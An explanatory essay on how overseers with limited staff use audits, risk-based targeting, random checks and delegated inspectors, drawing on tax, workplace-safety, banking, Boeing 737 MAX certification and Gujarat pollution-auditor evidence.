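Kleven and colleagues also tried to predict whose returns would need correcting. Measures of self-reported income explained about 17% of the variation. Social and economic traits, including sex, age, marriage, church membership and type of employer, together explained about 2%. This is weak evidence against tax morale as a reason people comply. Church membership is a poor measure of how someone feels about tax, and a sense of duty shared by nearly all Danes would not show up in a comparison between them.

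Danes also declared most of the income that only they knew about, which is hard to explain by fear alone unless they greatly overestimated what an examiner could find. The best evidence for tax morale, the willingness to pay without any threat, comes from a local church tax in Germany that the church had never enforced. Nadja Dwenger, Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2016) that about one in five people paid at least what they owed and the rest paid less.

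Appeals to conscience have a poor record of reducing tax evasion. In an experiment in Minnesota, letters about fairness and social norms had no effect on reported income. Letters in Uruguay listed the schools, police cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford if people evaded 10% less tax, and the firms that received them did not pay significantly more. Survey answers are also a poor guide to behavior. Bergolo and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of Uruguayans said that evading tax was never justifiable, though the country was losing an estimated 26% of its value-added tax to evasion. The letters may have been too weak to change morale, so their failure doesn't show that morale is unimportant, but it does suggest that a tax authority can't easily raise it.

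### Does a higher risk of audit change behavior?

In the year after the Danish audits, people who had been audited reported about 2,550 kroner (roughly $500) more income than the others, which was 45% of what the examiners had added to the average return. Nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. The tax authority then sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves of the sample, telling some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that it would audit half of their group. Without a letter, 13.4% of employees changed their pre-filled return. The letters raised this by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra changes increased the tax due. Letters promising a certain audit had about twice the effect of those giving a 50% chance.

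Bergolo and colleagues got a different result in Uruguay. They chose value-added tax because third-party reporting does little to protect it. The paper trail ends when a shop sells to a consumer, and firms can agree to leave sales off the books. The tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some received a routine letter, and others received the same letter with an added paragraph giving the audit risk and typical penalty for firms like theirs. The paragraph raised tax payments by 6.3% over the following year, which would mean evasion fell by about a quarter. In the second year the effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

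The researchers varied the stated risk at random, from 2% to 25%, by calculating it for each letter from a different sample of 50 similar firms. The size of the figure made no difference to what firms paid. The tenth of firms given the lowest figures, 2% to 5%, paid 8.8% more than firms sent the routine letter, and the tenth given the highest figures paid 5.6% more. A version of the Allingham–Sandmo model fitted to Uruguay's evasion rate predicted that each additional percentage point of risk would raise payments by about 4.5%, but the measured effect was 0.03%. In a separate group of high-risk firms, those told of a 50% chance of audit paid about as much as those told of a 25% chance.

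Firms also greatly overestimated the risk. The average firm without audit information believed it had a 41% chance of being audited within three years, while the true figure was about 12%. Firms that had received the statistics estimated 35%, yet they had paid more tax. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that audits work like scarecrows, because a reminder of them frightens people who don't work out the odds. The figures for firms' beliefs are rough, because they come from a small survey conducted nine months after the letters. But even a 41% risk would not deter a purely calculating firm, because with Uruguay's average penalty of about 31%, the risk would have to reach 77%.

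Bergolo and colleagues consider the difference between the two Danish letters economically negligible and consistent with their own findings. That seems a little dismissive of a doubled effect, but one of the letters made an audit certain, and people may treat certainty differently from any lower probability. In Minnesota, letters promising close examination did not have the expected effect of raising the income reported by the richest taxpayers, who if anything reported less, though that could have been chance.

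Some governments have gone beyond sending letters that threaten an audit. They have changed the actual risk of one and measured what officials did with public money. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public funds. He told a random selection of them that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labor should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 19%. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

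Any penalty should deter someone who is certain to be caught, so the remaining 19% shows that an audit falls well short of guaranteeing detection. An auditor can confirm that the receipts are in order without noticing that the road contains too little gravel, and even a damning report may not lead to punishment. Olken also found that officials in audited villages gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have shifted to forms that auditors were less likely to object to.

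Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the lottery to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. Avis, Ferraz and Finan attribute most of this reduction to politicians' fear of legal consequences, not of losing votes.

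Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig tested the threat of an audit in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018). Brazil's federal audit agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that their risk of an audit in the coming year was about 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. Officials in the high-risk group broke fewer rules when buying goods and services. The threat did not measurably improve local health care or compliance with the rules of Bolsa Família, the national cash program for poor families. Auditors can check purchases by reading contracts and bids, but a poorly run clinic may leave no evidence that would get anyone punished.

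These effects came from audit risks of 25% to 100%, or from an actual visit by auditors. None of these experiments tested whether a risk of 0.5% deters anyone.

### The 2025 cuts at the IRS

The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff in fiscal 2025 and had 17,517 left by January 2026, according to the Treasury inspector general's figures in the Journal of Accountancy. It started 30% fewer audits of individuals. Audit revenue fell 35%, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, after rising 41% the year before, when the agency was hiring. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* adds that the division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September 2025. Yet taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion that year.

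Total receipts are far too coarse a measure to show that people pay whether or not anyone audits them. The $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue is less than 0.1% of the total. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) puts the 13.2% growth in receipts over two years at only about 7% after inflation. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) shows that about two-thirds of the money was withheld income tax and payroll tax, most of which employers send in before their workers have a chance to evade it.

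Fiscal 2025 is also too early to judge the effect of the cuts on deterrence. Most people who filed that year were reporting what they had earned in 2024, and many had filed before the cuts took hold or became widely known. Any loss of deterrence would show up in later returns, chiefly in business income that only the taxpayer reports.

The fall in audit revenue also doesn't show that deterrence has weakened. Audit revenue comes from people the agency catches, so it would fall if the agency caught fewer of them, even if nobody had changed their behavior. Some of the decline in auditing also came before the cuts. Taxgirl reports that the IRS started 6,709 audits of partnerships in fiscal 2023, 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025, so most of that drop came while the agency was still hiring.

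Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). That doesn't settle the matter either, because most enforcement revenue, 87% in fiscal 2025, comes from collecting tax debts the IRS already knows about. By contrast, unreported income accounts for $539 billion of the $696 billion that the IRS estimates people failed to pay voluntarily and on time for 2022. The agency bases such estimates partly on completed audits, so nobody will be able to say for several years whether Americans hid more of their income after the cuts.

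## Where should a small inspectorate look?

An inspectorate that can visit only a few of the sites it oversees does the most good by going where a visit will prevent the most harm, which is not always where the records are worst. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that US workplace inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits if their agency had chosen workplaces differently.

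### Scoring, ranking and inspecting

In risk-based targeting, the overseer usually scores every case, ranks them, inspects from the top down until staff time runs out, and uses the results to improve the scoring.

OSHA ran a program of this kind from 1999 to 2014. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and scored them by injuries per 100 full-time workers. According to Johnson and colleagues, the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. For every 100 workers, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries bad enough to disrupt someone's work, compared with 2.3 for all private employers.

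The IRS, the US tax authority, targets its audits at the highest incomes. For tax year 2021, it audited 6.6% of individual returns with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those from $5 million to $10 million, and 0.9% of those from $1 million to $5 million. Natasha Sarin, a former Treasury official, says in NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) that the top 1% of earners account for roughly a third of all unpaid tax. Even so, the IRS did not audit about 14 out of 15 returns in the highest group.

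An inspectorate can rank its targets by the chance of a violation, the harm a violation would do, or the good an inspection would do, and these rankings can be very different. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS has historically selected tax returns for audit with a classifier, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. A pure classifier would rank a near-certain error of $300 above a one-in-three chance of a $300,000 error, although the second has an expected value of $100,000.

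The expected benefit of an inspection is the harm that would occur without it multiplied by the share of that harm it would prevent. Suppose that, without an inspection, a foundry would have 20 serious injuries over the next five years and a warehouse would have 12. An inspection would prevent 5% of the injuries at the foundry and 25% of those at the warehouse. Inspecting the warehouse would therefore prevent three injuries, compared with one at the foundry, even though the foundry is more dangerous.

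Nobody can observe the share of injuries an inspection prevents, because each workplace is either inspected or not, and its injury record shows only what happened in that case.

### What a lottery revealed about inspections

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading, because inspectors go to the more dangerous ones. Comparing a workplace before and after a visit is also misleading, because workplaces often get onto a target list after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

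OSHA's shortage of inspectors made it possible to avoid both problems. Area offices that couldn't visit every workplace on their list entered the number they could visit, and software picked that many at random. The workplaces it didn't pick had similar records, so their later injuries show roughly what would have happened at the chosen ones without a visit.

Johnson and colleagues used lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare 6,977 cases in which the software had picked a workplace with 9,164 in which it had passed one over. Being picked reduced serious injuries, meaning those that keep someone off work, by about 3.5% over five years. The effect of an inspection must be larger, because about a fifth of the picked workplaces were never inspected under the program and more than a quarter of the others eventually were. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection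 prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, is more cautious. Its *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* relies on the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which covered four years and found 4% fewer injuries, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. That estimate is conservative because it doesn't adjust for passed-over workplaces that were inspected later. But if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result that large about 7% of the time, and Arnold Ventures calls the evidence "highly suggestive but not yet strong".

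Other studies only partly settle the matter. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate trial with 2,520 worksites that found no statistically significant effect. However, the trial could rule out only reductions in injury rates of more than about 40%, so it provides little evidence on whether the true figure is 9% or zero. An earlier study of random inspections in California found a 9.4% fall in injury rates. According to Capital & Main, a California news outlet, that study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims and other sources independent of the records employers keep for OSHA. Inspections therefore probably reduce injuries, though perhaps by less than 9%.

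Even at the lower estimate, an inspection would save far more than the roughly $3,400 it cost OSHA. Johnson and colleagues put the cost of a serious injury to workers, employers and everyone else at about $54,000, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, before subtracting what employers spend on fixing hazards.

### Choosing better workplaces

The lottery also let Johnson and colleagues estimate which workplaces benefit most from an inspection. They trained machine-learning models on half of the randomized cases and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how many an inspection would prevent.

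In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces with the largest number of preventable injuries. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many. The estimated gain is up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. These figures come from reanalyzing past inspections, and a trial of either approach might show a smaller gain.

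It is good news for regulators that predicting harm worked almost as well as predicting benefit. Predicting benefit requires something like OSHA's lottery, but an agency can predict harm from ordinary records. A likely reason for the small difference is that if inspections prevent a similar percentage of injuries everywhere, they prevent the most where there are the most injuries. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate, which ignores this. A plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 6 has 60 injuries a year, while a plant with 50 workers and a rate of 12 has six, yet OSHA's list would put the smaller plant first. (The larger plant may take longer to inspect, which would reduce the gain from going there.)

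Better targeting makes each inspection more useful, but a growing population may still need more inspectors. If the number of workplaces doubles and the mix stays the same, the number of dangerous ones also doubles, and a fixed staff misses more than twice as many of them. The same staff would be enough only if the number of dangerous cases stayed fixed and the score could identify them. An overseer of AI agents would also need something to rank them by, and identical copies of a model might differ only in their tasks and in what their operators let them do.

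### Extra attention for some banks

Workplace inspectors make occasional visits, but bank supervisors deal with the same firms for years. Whether more of their time makes a bank safer is hard to tell, because they spend the most time on large and troubled banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem by using the 12 districts into which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country. Supervisors spend extra hours on the largest banks in their district, even after allowing for size, complexity and known problems. A bank that ranks near the top in one district could rank much lower in another.

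Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts, where those banks were not among the largest. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending, and their earnings were steadier. A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The reduction in risk was greatest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

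This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because being larger than neighboring banks may bring other advantages, such as less competition. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. They also can't say what the supervisors did that helped. If the effect is real, though, the Federal Reserve may have missed an opportunity with the matched banks, which looked much the same on paper but received less attention because they had larger neighbors.

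### Waiting for complaints

An overseer can look for trouble or wait for someone to report it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, the overseer examines a sample of activity on its own initiative. In a fire alarm system, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and it investigates when they do.

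McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress, which seemed to neglect its job of overseeing federal agencies, was relying on alarms, which are less work for Congress because other people do most of the watching. Bawn's *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* adds that the prospect of complaints can itself keep agencies in line, and that Congress can make it easier for groups it favors to be heard.

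An alarm works only if someone notices the problem, recognizes it as a violation and knows where to report it. That person must also have more to gain than to lose by speaking up, and whistleblowers inside a company often don't. The overseer then needs enough staff to investigate and a way to tell whether the complaint is true.

Injury records show how easily these conditions fail. Studies cited by Johnson and colleagues found that employers report amputations quite accurately, but are more likely to misreport hearing loss and illnesses that are harder to diagnose. Young workers and workers in states with less generous compensation are less likely than others to tell their employer about an injury. Among public agencies, Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones and that watchdog groups and the press follow them less closely. An overseer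 who hears no complaints from such places can't conclude that nothing is wrong.

Complaints are also a biased guide to where the harm is. Bawn points out that people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decisions they complain about. A well-organized industry may complain about every inconvenience, while people who each lose a few dollars say nothing.

### How targeting goes wrong

Scores based on old data can mislead inspectors. OSHA chose workplaces by their injury rates from two years earlier, and a dangerous plant might have fixed its machines since then. OSHA's list of hazardous industries also stopped changing in 2003, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped updating the underlying data. Old data was less of a problem for the prediction models. Johnson and colleagues found that models trained on data from 2001 to 2006 chose workplaces for 2007 to 2010 about as well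 as models trained on the whole decade.

People may also learn the rule and change their behavior to avoid inspection. A workplace just above the cutoff for OSHA's primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it, so employers had a reason to leave a few injuries out of their reports. Johnson and colleagues looked for a suspicious cluster of workplaces just below the cutoff and found none. The cutoff usually changed every year, which made it hard to aim for, and OSHA audited a random sample of injury reports and imposed large fines for false ones.

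The threat of an OSHA inspection didn't seem to make targeted workplaces safer either. Among workplaces that weren't inspected, those just above the cutoff had about as many injuries the following year as those just below it. OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so most probably didn't know that their risk of inspection had gone up. A regulator that keeps its targeting rule secret makes it harder to game, but gives up much of the deterrence that an announced priority might provide.

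The most serious weakness is that a score can't reveal risks that are missing from its data. For most of the program's history, OSHA's survey left out workplaces with fewer than 40 employees, so its list could not include them however dangerous they were. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that follow all the rules and misses violators whose injury rates look low because of inaccurate reporting. OSHA tried to catch some of these violators by adding to its list each year a few workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered the survey.

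### Why some checks stay random

An overseer that inspects only high-scoring cases doesn't find out what is happening in the others, so it can't correct a score that is too low for some group. The IRS therefore selects about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, to discover new kinds of evasion and to train the formula that scores other returns.

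In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues used these audits to measure how much is lost by selecting returns at random. The IRS had already audited every return in their data, which covered 2006 to 2014, so the researchers knew what each audit would find. They had several algorithms choose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000.

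| How the algorithm chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimating underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |

Targeting audits more than tripled the tax they found. It also spared some honest taxpayers, since the share of audits that found less than $200 fell from 53% to 37%. But it gave a distorted picture of the whole population. Choosing even 10% of the audits at random cut that distortion by more than half, and the small loss of revenue was within the margin of error.

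Henderson and colleagues also tested a method that gives every return some chance of selection and riskier returns a higher chance. To estimate the total, it weights each result by one divided by the return's chance of selection, so a return with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 returns. The method found $41.5 million, and its estimates had almost no systematic error, though they varied more from run to run than those from purely random audits.

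Random audits miss what examiners overlook. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the IRS's estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion after a statistical adjustment for evasion that examiners miss. Random audits also take up honest people's time, and a chance of selection well below 1% probably does little to deter dishonest people. Random audits are mainly useful for showing where the score is wrong.

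NPR reports that after the staff cuts of 2025, IRS head Frank Bisignano told lawmakers the agency was using technology to target audits more efficiently. Better targeting could make up for some of the lost staff. Henderson and colleagues found that a modern prediction model outperformed one resembling the IRS's long-standing formula. But the IRS needs people to build such models and to carry out the audits that train them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. FedScoop adds that officials expect fewer audits to mean less training data. One official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model for choosing audits because "the program may no longer have staff to conduct the audits".

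## What happens when overseers delegate the checking?

Delegation keeps an oversight body small, but it does little to reduce the total amount of checking, and it makes the overseers depend on the checkers' reports. Whether they can trust those reports depends largely on who controls the checkers' pay and whether anyone redoes part of the checkers' work.

### The arithmetic of layers

If each supervisor oversees ten people, one million workers need 100,000 supervisors. Those supervisors need 10,000 supervisors of their own, and so on through layers of 1,000, 100 and 10 to one person at the top. That makes 111,111 supervisors in six layers.

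If N is the number of workers and s is the span, the hierarchy has about log N / log s layers and (N − 1) / (s − 1) supervisors. In a large workforce, supervisors are therefore a fixed fraction of about 1/(s − 1) of the workers, or one for every nine workers when the span is ten. (Real firms have uneven spans, so measured ratios of managers to workers differ from this.)

If the workforce grows from 1 million to 10 million, the hierarchy needs only one more layer and still has one person at the top, but the total number of supervisors rises to 1,111,111. The total grows in proportion to the workforce (a scaling exponent of 1), while the number of people at the top stays constant (an exponent of 0).

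A wider span requires far fewer supervisors. With a span of 100, one million workers need only 10,101. Few managers could direct 100 people's work, but someone who only checks samples of it might cover that many or more.

### What gets lost between layers

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that a hierarchy loses control as it gets taller, because each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended. If each layer preserves 90% of that intent, 0.9^6, or 53%, remains after six layers. Information is lost in the same way as it moves up, since every manager summarizes what subordinates reported.

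| Span of control | Layers above 1 million workers | Supervisors | Share that survives at 90% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | about 250,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 6 | 111,111 | 53% |
| 100 | 3 | 10,101 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,001 | 81% |

These losses can limit how large a firm should grow. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the top wanted would produce twice what she costs, including her share of her supervisors' pay. If each supervisor oversees ten people, a firm of 100,000 workers has five layers and earns 18% more than it spends. A firm of 1 million has six layers and earns only 6% more than it spends, though its total profit is larger. At 10 million workers and seven layers, less than half of the top's intent survives and the firm loses money. Losses would compound in the same way across layers of AI overseers if each layer lost some of the intent.

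Calvo and Wellisz replied in 1978 that the loss depends on how supervision works. They showed that if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, the number of layers in the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm. An employee who knows when the boss is watching can work only at those times. If a foreman does this too, he watches his crew only while his own manager watches him, and the lost time multiplies from layer to layer. But if anyone might be watched at any moment, people in every layer have a reason to keep working, so no loss builds up across the layers.

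This addresses laziness better than misunderstanding, because an honest, hardworking manager can still garble a message. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, extended Williamson's model by letting the quality of communication between layers change over time. From their simulations, they conjectured that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. A simulation can show that the result follows from certain assumptions, but real firms can also replace managers or remove layers.

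The person at the top can also bypass the layers. She can compare the work of a few hundred randomly chosen workers with the reports she received about it, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of layers.

### What a board knows

A company's board sits above all the layers of management. In surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, US directors have typically reported spending roughly 250 hours a year on each board. At that rate, the ten directors of a company with 50,000 employees together work one hour for about every 36,000 hours its employees work.

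Directors can't see much of a company for themselves in that time. Executives usually draft the agenda, write the papers and decide which subordinates will present. Outside auditors give the board a second source of information, but they concentrate on the financial statements and work mostly from the company's own records. They can also fail along with the managers, as Enron's did.

Boeing's directors seem to have had this problem with safety. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue them over two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that directors heard about it only when management chose to raise it. The judge had to accept their account at that stage, and the case never went to trial.

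### The Boeing 737 MAX

The government also relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about the plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has to approve each new design and then each finished aircraft. Since 2009 it has delegated much of this work through a program called Organization Designation Authorization, under which some Boeing employees carry out tests and inspections on the FAA's behalf.

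*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports staffing figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while the unit inside Boeing that did most of the certification work had 1,500 people. There were about 32 delegates for each overseer, compared with thousands of tax returns or workplaces per official at other agencies. But the FAA's engineers also had certification work of their own, and the delegates were judging an extremely complicated machine.

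The FAA's most serious failure concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down. *Oversight Agency Faults FAA on 737 MAX Certification* (Werfelman, 2021) reports that MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that together killed 346 people.

The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which features of the 737 Max differed significantly from earlier 737s. Boeing did not include the MCAS flight-control software, so the FAA did not focus on it. Boeing's safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS. Boeing later expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds in normal flight and gave it much more power to lower the nose. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on these changes.

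According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in test flights had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane had not. Boeing also mentioned the expansion in briefings to FAA staff while playing down its importance. Information therefore got lost inside the FAA as well as on its way there from Boeing.

FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the plane entered service. The FAA then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing that draft when the second plane crashed.

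The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. Gates describes documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed these staff to approve work without enough time to review it. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a man who tested engines for the FAA while he was also responsible for getting them ready to pass.

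The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) recalled warning the FAA in 2011 to monitor delegated staff more closely, while a joint government-industry report in 2012 urged it to delegate more. Aviation Airport Development Law's *DOT Inspector General Finds Challenges in Achievement of FAA’s Safety Mission* (2019) reports that the FAA had overseen only 4% of the personnel who certified companies supplying parts to the main manufacturers.

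### Taking authority back and returning it

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final approvals for individual planes, for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to reform certification and limit companies' interference with delegated staff.

Boeing reorganized its unit to protect the staff, but Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) reports that an expert panel found managers could still control the staff's salaries and furlough rankings. According to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, the panel also found that the staff, by then about 1,000 people, feared retaliation for speaking up.

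In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. A factory photograph showed the panel with bolts missing in three visible places. Boeing had delivered the plane the previous October, when only FAA employees could issue its airworthiness certificate. The FAA had therefore taken back the final check, but this was not enough, probably because a final inspection can't reveal everything that happened earlier on the production line.

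The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) describes how the FAA watched that line. Its inspectors carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors chose what to audit partly based on which processes they had experience with, usually announced their visits, and rarely came outside the first weekday shift. Boeing's workers could therefore often tell when someone would be watching, and Calvo and Wellisz would expect losses under those conditions. The FAA's audit system also recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the agency couldn't calculate how often processes failed.

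The FAA was also slow to handle complaints from delegated staff. Of the 34 allegations of undue pressure that the inspector general reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The FAA managers who proposed returning certification authority to Boeing in August 2023 did not know about the open cases. One of them said the quality of Boeing's planes had steadily improved, but the inspector general analyzed the same inspection data and found that the average number of problems per 737 had risen by nearly three since December 2020.

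The FAA later found a better way to test Boeing's inspectors. Starting in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA performed the final checks in alternating weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that their findings were similar, and that in July 2026 the agency gave Boeing back the authority to certify all 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA had also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47. *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries* (Holloway, 2026) reports that in October the agency approved the 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, after years of delay.

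The comparison is useful evidence, but Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own. It shows that they can do the job properly under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing results. It also covered only finished planes, whereas the FAA missed MCAS in a new design. The inspector general lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models.

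Delegation has not made flying dangerous overall. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* (2024) counts 15 deaths in crashes of US airlines from 2013 to 2022, over more than 175 million flight hours, and notes that design and manufacturing faults have rarely played a significant role in airline crashes. But airlines, pilots and accident investigators all contribute to that safety record, so we can't tell from it how well delegated certification works. The report also says that the FAA has trouble recruiting and retaining inspectors and plans to keep relying heavily on delegation.

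### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix delegated checking comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would make them more honest.

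Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the formal rules seemed strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, but a proper audit cost up to about $800, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements they reported.

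The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers call these repeat measurements backchecks.
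- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some of those auditors' readings too, which showed how inaccurate the old system was. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the backchecks found that only 41% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, but only 19% of the backcheck readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

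In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of their readings for smoke particles just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

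The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of extreme readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

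The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money had its own effect. Backchecks may have had one too, since auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants outside the reform. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that can choose its auditor will prefer a lenient one, even if the regulator pays, and a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

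### When to trust a delegate

Checking the checkers can take far less work than checking everyone they oversee. If an auditor falsifies 29% of her readings, the average under Gujarat's old system, ten backchecks of randomly chosen readings have a 97% chance of including at least one false reading. The number of backchecks needed therefore depends on the number of auditors, not on how many readings they take. An auditor who falsified only 1% of her readings would be much harder to catch. Pollution also changes from day to day, so a single mismatch between a reading and its backcheck is weak evidence of falsification.

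A backcheck can test only what the delegate has reported. If the FAA had repeated a random sample of Boeing's tests, it might have confirmed every result and still missed MCAS, because Boeing had not presented the software as important. An overseer therefore has to choose some of the topics for review itself, which requires the original design data and engineers who can understand it. This is expensive, and the need for it grows with the complexity of what the delegates are judging.

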